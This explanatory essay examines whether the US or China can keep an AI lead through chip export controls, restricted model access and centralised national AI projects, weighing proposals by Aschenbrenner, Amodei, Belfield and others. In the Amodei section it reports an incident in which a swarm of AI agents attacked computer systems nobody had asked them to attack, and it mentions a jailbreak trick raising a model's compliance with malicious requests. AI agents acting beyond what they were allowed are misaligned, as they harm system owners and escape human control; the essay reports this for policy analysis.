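# Can a country keep its AI lead by restricting access and centralising its programme?

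## What an AI lead consists of, and how it can be restricted or centralised

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the United States is ahead. American firms have several times the computing power of Chinese ones, and their best models usually reach a given level of ability some months earlier. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national security as well as trade. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026 both governments extended their restrictions to models and researchers, and increased their control over how AI firms work. Supporters expect such measures to preserve a national lead, while critics expect them to weaken it, because a country that restricts access may lose customers, foreign researchers and the goodwill of allies, and gives its rival a reason to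 develop its own supplies.

### From lithography machine to trained model

Very few companies control the early stages of the long supply chain behind frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. The most important buyer of these machines is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, TSMC manufactures nearly all the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their chips and have TSMC make them. Nvidia is the largest designer, with about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and two-thirds of the computing capacity in use.

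An AI chip's processor works through numbers faster than ordinary memory can supply them, so designers surround it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is the most expensive component of the chip and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's supply. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package, and packaging capacity is scarce too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025.

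Manufacturers assemble the packaged chips into devices, the devices into servers, and the servers into data-centre racks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity comparable to the peak demand of the state of New York. To train a model, a developer runs thousands of these chips together for weeks, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The same kinds of chip then run the finished model for its users. Compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models, is therefore the largest expense in the business. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown.

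China has had to build a second chip supply chain. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, recounts that during the first Trump administration the United States blocked Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, from using TSMC and kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. Huawei now designs China's leading AI chip, the Ascend. Chinese chip factories, above all SMIC, have to make advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines. Those machines cannot draw the finest features in one exposure, so SMIC patterns the same layer several times. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of a flaw, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work. Huawei compensates in part by wiring large numbers of weaker chips into one system, which uses more electricity. Its Ascend series accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

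The US government can restrict the chip supply chain at several points, but most of those points are in other countries. ASML, which makes lithography machines, is regulated by the Dutch government, and the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung by South Korea's. American controls on lithography or memory therefore depend heavily on whether those governments cooperate.

### Four measures of a lead

Compute is the easiest part of a lead to count. The compute gap is the ratio of the compute available to one country's firms to that available to another's. Analysts measure compute in chips, in gigawatts of data-centre power, or in chip-equivalents, which convert different chips into a number of standard ones, usually Nvidia's H100. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio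 of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Some disagreement is to be expected, because Epoch AI works from customs and production data, which help to show which country a chip is in but not who uses it, and Chinese firms can rent chips abroad.

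The second measure is the model gap, which is the number of months one side takes to match the other side's best model. Politicians and newspapers quote this measure most often, and it also changes the fastest.

Talent is harder to count, because a researcher who grew up in Hangzhou and works in San Francisco is part of China's talent by origin and America's by workplace. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, in 2022. Wang points out that many researchers from China work in American laboratories, which offer higher salaries, more compute and strong colleagues. Where researchers work matters more today to whether a lead lasts, but their origin matters to where they might go next.

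The fourth measure is adoption abroad, meaning how much the rest of the world builds on a country's models and chips. The United States is weaker on this measure than the quality of its models would suggest. Most leading Chinese laboratories release open weights, so anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own machines. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, as Chan reports, and developers have built more derivative models on Chinese foundations than on American ones. American companies still earn far more money from their models. A company that rents out a model over the internet collects revenue and can cut a customer off, while one that gives its weights away can do neither, though it may shape the tools and habits that develop around the model. Free, downloadable models appeal to governments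 that want sovereign AI (models and data centres that no foreign state can switch off).

These measures can diverge. A country short of compute can still produce a strong model by putting much of what it has into one training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls constrain a country's whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run. A compute shortage tends to limit first how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how many users it can serve. Chinese laboratories have also used more efficient designs to get more from their compute, and some have used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan credits both, but argues that distillation alone cannot explain how good the Chinese models are.

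A policy can also strengthen a country's lead on one measure while weakening it on another. Before 2023 Nvidia held 90% or more of the Chinese market for AI chips; by 2025, after successive rounds of American controls, Chinese designers had nearly 41% of it. The controls made large-scale compute harder for Chinese laboratories to get, but they also helped to create a market for Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Whether the controls were worthwhile depends on which measure matters most, and the two countries have different priorities. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as focusing on frontier capability and China as focusing on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. The American company Anthropic, which sells frontier models and wants tighter controls on China, defines a commanding lead by model intelligence, adoption and global distribution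 together. The United States does not clearly meet that standard, which requires more than having the best model.

### How wide the model gap is

The best Chinese open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the leading closed models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, used a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that stays comparable over time. Kimi scored 337. Raschka measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high, which was the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By the same method, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

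Under this method, a model falls one day further behind every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because another 29 days passed. The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, as Willison (2026) recorded at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting from then gives a lag of only 52 days. On 23 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi second in the world on its main index, with 55 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. Seventeen days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and the gap widened again.

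In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The estimate covers only cyber skills and omits the model Raschka measured, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched a week later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests on slightly older Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the step between two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

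The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, and a laboratory trying to catch up has good reason to do so. If that explains the difference, public tests understate the gap.

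All these figures compare open models with closed ones. They approximate the gap between China and the United States only because the best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones closed. They also cover only models that outsiders can use, which is the most serious weakness in the evidence. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American laboratory keeps a finished model in-house for *a* months and a Chinese laboratory keeps its own for *c* months. If the measured gap is *g*, the real gap is *g* + *a* − *c*. With invented but plausible values of three months for *g*, four for *a* and one for *c*, the real gap is six months. Few people outside the laboratories know *a* or *c*. A government review before release would lengthen *a*, and the public gap would shrink although neither side's ability had changed.

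For released models, three to four months is a fair estimate of the gap in general ability, with a gap nearer six months in cybersecurity and perhaps longer on private tests. Wang's estimate of a six-to-nine-month American lead is higher than most of these, but it could still be right for what the laboratories hold internally.

### What a state can restrict

Governments restrict chips mainly through export controls, rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or people. These controls can cover finished chips, or the HBM and lithography machines needed to make them. Controls on chips take effect sooner, making it hard for a firm to fill its next data centre, while controls on lithography machines make it hard for a country to build a chip industry over the following decade. The most common way around the controls is diversion, the movement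 of controlled chips to a barred buyer, usually through a third country.

A firm can rent chips in a data centre in another country and use them over a network. Rules on shipping chips do not cover this remote access because the chips never move. The government therefore needs separate rules for data centres, setting who may rent compute, how much they may rent, and what checks the data centre must make on its customers. Chan lists overseas compute among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones.

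A state can restrict foreign access to AI models by ordering a company to stop serving foreign users or by forbidding it to publish weights. It can later lift an order to stop service. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that the United States suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under an export-control order in June 2026 and let it resume on 1 July. But nobody can recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them. Limits on access also hinder distillation, which needs many of the stronger model's answers.

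People are the last of the four parts of an AI lead. A government can refuse visas to foreign researchers, bar them from certain laboratories, or stop its own researchers from leaving or taking jobs abroad. American export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Unlike chips, researchers respond to how a country treats them, so a rule that keeps know-how in may also keep new recruits away.

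### From voluntary testing to a national project

Centralisation is the movement of decisions, compute or staff in AI development from many firms to the state or to one project. Its weakest form is voluntary testing, in which companies let the government test a model before release but can ignore the findings. Under licensing, a firm needs the state's permission to train or release a model, perhaps only above a set amount of training compute. Several governments already use such thresholds to impose lighter duties. A state that allocates compute also decides which firms receive chips and electricity, though the firms still compete and choose their own methods. If laboratories merge, they pool staff, model weights and data centres and stop competing with each other. The most centralised form is a national project, a single state-directed effort that holds most of a country's frontier compute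 and talent.

Pooling compute is the main attraction of the later stages. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the United States had nine times China's compute, as Parrack estimates, and five American laboratories shared it equally while China put everything into one project, each American laboratory would have 1.8 times the compute of the Chinese project. The United States would still have nine times as much compute overall, but no single American project could use all of it.

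Restriction and centralisation can vary independently. A government can ban chip exports without directing its own laboratories, or direct its laboratories closely while they release their models openly. In practice, one tends to lead to the other, since a state that has gathered its best researchers and model weights in one place will want to guard them.

The United States restricts a great deal but centralises little. It controls exports of chips and chipmaking tools, while private firms decide which models to build. Under a framework the White House presented to them in August 2026, these firms may volunteer new models for a 30-day government review. China restricts its models less, since its laboratories publish so many of them. It centralises semiconductor development, in an effort Chan likens to a Manhattan Project, while many developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai,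 compete to build models.

The question applies to both the United States and China. If Moonshot's next model passed the best American one, Beijing would have to decide whether to still let the company publish the weights and its researchers travel, and whether to fold the company into a state programme. Publishing weights has helped Chinese laboratories win a following abroad, but it would also give the new model to every American competitor on the day of release.

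## The case for a restricted, centralised national programme

Some advocates of an American lead in AI think it is a mistake to leave development in private hands, as export controls and voluntary testing do. They want the government to bring the leading developers into a national project and guard the results as closely as nuclear weapons designs. The argument reached a wide audience in June 2024 through "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

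OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April, by his account because he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the company regarded this as a leak. Alongside the essays he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at every intellectual task, so he has money at stake in the progress he predicts. He presents the national project mainly as a forecast. He expected the government to react late and suddenly, as it had to Covid-19 in March 2020, and some form of AGI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In December 2026 private firms still run American AI development. He also defends the project on its merits, as the only sane option among bad ones.

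In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the idea official support. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI as its first recommendation. All 12 commissioners approved the report, though the Commission only advises Congress. The following spring, Harris and Harris (2025) described how a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks, might work. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. They want the government to start securing AI development at once, whether or not it launches a full national project.

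The combined argument has five premises:

1. Powerful AI will decide which countries hold military power. (This sets the stakes for both secrecy and speed.)
2. Private firms cannot protect their models and methods from a foreign state's spies. (Secrecy)
3. A country wastes its lead if it scatters its compute among competing firms. (Speed)
4. Only a state can bring together enough chips, electricity and security-cleared staff. (Speed for the chips and electricity, secrecy for the staff)
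5. A short lead is enough if the country guards it well. (Mainly secrecy)

Someone can accept the premises about secrecy but reject those about speed, or the reverse. In its recommendation, the Commission addresses money and priority but does not mention secrecy.

### Why AI would decide military power

In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqi army was about as large as the US-led coalition's and had had time to dig in, but its technology was 20 to 30 years older. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

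Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and so to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, at least ten times the historical one, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years or more of ordinary progress, about the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks the leading country might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, for instance by finding its submarines and mobile launchers. The comparison holds only if weapons can be built and deployed almost as fast as AI can design them, which Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make possible.

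### Why firms could not keep the secrets

A thief could steal a finished model's weights from an AI laboratory, or the methods that let a developer get a better model from the same compute. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* calls these methods algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner considers their theft the more urgent problem, because laboratories are already developing the methods that future systems will use.

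Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods raise the efficiency of compute by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Two years of secret progress would therefore be worth about ten times as much compute, and four years about a hundred times. He also estimated in 2024 that export controls perhaps tripled what Chinese laboratories paid for compute. On these figures, one year's leaked methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

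Some critics reply that stolen methods are of little use without the practical skill of the people who developed them. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese laboratories already know how to carry out large training runs, and that an hour-long call would be enough to explain the methods they lack.

Aschenbrenner cites the case of a Google employee charged by American prosecutors with stealing AI code as evidence of weak security. According to the indictment, he evaded immediate detection by pasting code into a note-taking application and saving it as PDF files. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the laboratories, rated itself at level 0 on a security scale that ran to 4. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal a finished AGI even after a private crash programme to improve security, if the theft were its top priority. Harris and Harris go further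 and call all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Much of their evidence is also anonymous testimony. One researcher, for example, described a running joke that their American employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory.

If these claims are right, racing ahead without better security does not help the United States. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," Harris and Harris write. In their scenario, an American company nears superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, sabotages the company's remaining work and has its own firms finish building it. American intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies, so China might also learn of a breakthrough before the US government did.

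Aschenbrenner admits that the government has a mixed record on security, and he thinks private companies could stop ordinary industrial espionage, as some trading firms already do. But only a government can threaten leakers with prison, vet employees intensively and draw on the expertise of agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). There may be a route short of a national project. The talk *Security* describes a cross-industry task force of about 40 people that wants American laboratories to have the option of the highest security level within three years.

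Strict security would slow research, which Aschenbrenner treats as a collective action problem. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose to its competitors. If every American laboratory accepts it, the country's lead still grows at 90% of its former pace, whereas theft would have eliminated the lead. The 10% is only an illustration, and the real slowdown could be larger. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, state-proof security would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot".

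Aschenbrenner takes his precedent from nuclear physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe ruled graphite out because of a faulty measurement. The German project had no published result to check this against and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

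### Why a state would be faster

One argument for a centralised programme is that it would be faster, because American compute is divided among competing laboratories and none of them can use all of it. Aschenbrenner wants to bring the best scientists together and use every available chip. He expects electricity to become a tighter limit than chips, because the largest training clusters may need 100 gigawatts. He notes that in a decade China added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects spent years waiting for permits. A government that treated AI as a wartime priority could shorten that wait.

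The Commission suggests that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also suggests that Congress direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which defence orders suppliers must fill first. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken argued that the United States had to be the first mover and should assume that China could surprise it at any time. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had relied on contracts with industry, but he left the details to the executive branch.

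Supporters of a large state effort disagree about how centralised it should be. *Memos to the President*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, recommends several AGI programmes in parallel, because AGI depends on more than hardware and a country can afford more than one attempt. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general's command, which would speed up permits and construction. The memo leaves the question of nationalisation open.

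Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, support a national AI effort but oppose making it secret. Their model is Apollo, which was a public, civilian programme. At its height it cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, 0.4% of national output a year, which would be $100 billion today. The new programme would pay for power stations, shared data and research that companies neglect, and would help the rest of the economy to use AI. They think trying to keep AGI knowledge secret would probably fail and would slow American progress. They also reject the premise that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that would decide military power by itself.

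A single project might also be better able to slow down. Aschenbrenner argues for speed partly so that the leading country can use some of its lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run when tests give worrying results. Competing companies find this hard, because a company that pauses alone falls behind.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive militarily if AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. For safety he wants about two years, and he writes that two months would leave no margin. The current lead in released models is far shorter than two years, so unless the laboratories have a much larger lead in private, the project he proposes would have to widen the lead as well as guard it.

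### What the project would look like

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, cloud companies and AI laboratories, modelled on the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than the army employing AI researchers directly. The laboratories would merge nominally by choice, but under heavy pressure. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for a vast computing cluster. Congress as a whole knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. Close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, would join. Other countries would receive the technology's peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Private companies could develop civilian uses once the dangerous early period had passed.

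*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed public design, but takes no position on whether the project is a good idea. It assumes that the government controls AGI development directly, and suggests that the Defense Production Act might make this possible. The act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A government that used it to take most of the chips could in effect ban frontier training outside the project without nationalising a company. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

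Aschenbrenner wants data centres that are cut off from outside networks and protected as well as the most secure military bases. The same rules would cover the clusters that run finished models, since those also hold the weights. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA would regularly test security by trying to break in. Harris and Harris add that American data centres rely on Chinese components that could conceal spying equipment, and that replacing those suppliers would take years. They also warn that many researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals whom Beijing could pressure. Strict vetting would therefore exclude some of the people the project needs.

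Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president could not shut down a disconnected data centre remotely, so the order would have to go through a designated person inside. Junior technical staff could also halt a training run immediately if they saw signs of extreme danger, but would need more senior approval to extend the pause. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would vote before and after the main phase of training, before staff used the model internally, and before it gained access to further systems. Each time, the developers would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

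One clear advantage of a single project in this design is that it can set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American competitor will ignore it. Hastings-Woodhouse would also keep the people who assess China's progress separate from those who build the models, so that nobody exaggerates the threat to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks.

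Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers can yet produce convincing safety evidence for systems far beyond today's, so she concludes that following her protocols would in effect delay AGI. She accepts this delay, and warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than leaving AI in private hands.

### What the position depends on

The five premises rest on assumptions about timing and about China, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct in order to criticise them in *Against racing to AGI*. Supporters of a race assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it the power to dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets that power, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Together, these assumptions create a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a country scores 4 by racing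 and 3 by holding back; if the rival races, the country scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, although two countries that both held back would each score 3 instead of 2. Only the order of the numbers matters, and a different order would remove the reason to race.

The argument from secrecy holds only if theft would be a large part of how China catches up and the government can prevent thefts that companies cannot. The argument from speed holds only if one project, or a few large ones, would outpace many competing firms. For both to hold, the project must also stay fast under the vetting and isolation that secrecy demands. The lead then has to last long enough for the government to turn it into military strength and still leave time for safety. All of this requires a competent government. Aschenbrenner writes that he is not confident a state project would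 handle the safety decisions well, though he expects startups to handle them worse.

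## The case for denying chips to the rival while supplying allies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese lead but would not put American AI into a single state project. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to their adversaries. Private companies would keep competing to build frontier models. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

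He would base regulation of the companies on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. This amounts to licensing, a fairly mild form of centralisation.

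### Why slowing down depends on the rival

Amodei was already arguing for chip controls in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors with a strong, cheap model. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he predicted that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. If China did catch up, he doubted that parity would last, because China could direct more talent and capital to military uses of AI and had a large industrial base.

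Anthropic has since described the compute lead as a window that may close. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) ranked compute above energy and talent among the resources a lead requires. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in compute compounds. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models increasingly help build their successors. If the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off access to chips rented abroad and curbs distillation, Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. If it does not, Chinese laboratories could stay within a few months of the frontier or overtake it.

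People disagree about how well the controls work. Chan points out that the shortage has pushed Chinese laboratories to build more efficient models and China to develop its own chip supply chain. Anthropic replies that finding efficient methods itself takes compute, and that Beijing was subsidising its chipmakers years before the controls began.

Anthropic also thinks a close race is bad for safety, because companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take less care over misuse, but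 they do not show that a close race is the cause.

Amodei (2026) used the lead as an argument for going slower in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) had begun to speed up the whole industry since the summer. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

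Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers spent the time on making models safe. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has already begun to do this.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
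3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

China limits how far the first two steps can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the size of their companies' lead over Chinese ones. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and drop to half their usual pace, while Chinese laboratories keep to theirs. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. In that year the Americans have made six months of progress, so they have delayed dangerous models by six months, the size of the original lead. Slowing by a different amount would change when the lead ran out, but not the total delay.

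If chip controls hold Chinese laboratories to three-quarters of their usual pace, the same lead lasts two years and the delay doubles to 12 months. In general, with a lead of *L* months, an American pace of *s* and a Chinese pace of *r* (both as fractions of the usual pace), the delay is *L*(1 − *s*)/(*r* − *s*) months if *r* is larger than *s*. Otherwise, the lead never runs out.

China trails the US by only three to four months in released models, so without restrictions on China, a slowdown could last only about that long, far short of a year or two. Amodei therefore combines the slowdown with tighter restrictions. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He expects such measures to widen the American lead significantly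 over three to five years.

A country that uses up its whole lead on caution ends up level with its rival, in the close race that Anthropic wants to avoid. Amodei writes that the United States can pace its development without losing its lead, but this is true only if the controls slow China at least as much as the safety rules slow American companies. The larger lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 may also come too late, since Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within a year. In the plan's favour, a Chinese laboratory that relies on distilling American models would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

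Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Anthropic argues that China is most likely to cooperate when the United States is well ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats that Washington should work with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline shows that some cooperation can coexist with chip controls, though it commits either side to much less than a limit on the pace of development would. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

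### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would gain commercially from some of these measures. Cheap Chinese open models compete with its closed ones, so a shortage of chips in China weakens its competitors. Curbs on distillation protect its product, and a government campaign to export American AI could bring it customers. Anthropic's business is not selling chips, so companies such as Nvidia bear most of the lost sales in China.

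Critics in both countries have made this point. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who thinks Amodei wants to protect his company's competitive advantage. The website belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, which has its own reasons to oppose the controls. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. Other parts of the plan, including mandatory tests and a limit on Anthropic's own pace, would cost the company money. Anthropic's interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for versions from people who do not sell AI models.

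### A partnership between allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a much closer union. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would train frontier models for all its members. Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European Union countries such as the Netherlands and France could join. Companies at every stage of the supply chain could also join, from ASML, TSMC and Nvidia to OpenAI and Anthropic.

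The members would share the cost, which Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The Netherlands and the East Asian members would contribute chipmaking, Britain and Canada would provide researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia would supply cheap electricity. The main computing cluster would probably be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allies pay different amounts for different levels of access. He admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

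People often call such schemes a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory where rival states have worked together. Belfield thinks this comparison fails for China because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics, and Chinese participation would make it too easy to steal models. He would leave China out, but the partnership could later reassure it by sharing edited safety assessments and test results.

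Control of chips would hold the partnership together. The partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and using them for a pilot training run. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. After each training run, the partnership would pass the used chips to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries. Governments would not have to ban private frontier models, because a company without the newest chips could not train one.

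Belfield also proposes a separate agreement under which members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any country without approved safety rules. Countries could not avoid this for long by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years. To stay near the frontier, a country would have to keep good relations with the suppliers.

The fourth of Belfield's five stages would reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one, ending the competition between companies that Amodei wants to keep. Belfield accepts that this could leave fewer approaches to AI and stifle innovation. It would also make his partnership nearly as centralised as a national project, although the partnership has the same allies as Amodei's coalition.

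Belfield's partnership would give other countries more influence than a national project would. Aschenbrenner would also admit close allies to his national project, but they could still have little influence, as happened in the Manhattan Project, his model. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no part in the decisions, and after the war they could not get access to the bomb. In Belfield's partnership, the US government would still have the final say, but it would have to consult members who could withdraw their money, staff and supplies. He argues that this would make reckless decisions less likely and give China less reason to fear a surprise attack, which would be hard to plan in secret among so many partners.

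Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, using his own judgement rather than measurement. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. The national project ranks first on security. More partners mean more possible spies, and he notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.

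### The allies' consent

Both plans need the consent of other countries. Belfield writes that chip controls rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which have taken part because they share American concerns about China and value the alliance. Anthropic, for example, wants to stop the servicing of China's existing deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch company ASML makes most of those machines, so the United States would find this very hard without the Dutch government's help.

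The controls cost allies sales to China. In return, allies expect American chips, AI models and military protection. The bargain gets worse for them when any of these becomes less certain. An order to stop serving foreign users, for example, affects Dutch and Korean companies as well as Chinese ones. Anthropic describes a cycle in which a strong lead attracts allies, who then strengthen the lead. The cycle could also run in reverse if the American government cuts off its allies and loses their help in cutting off China.

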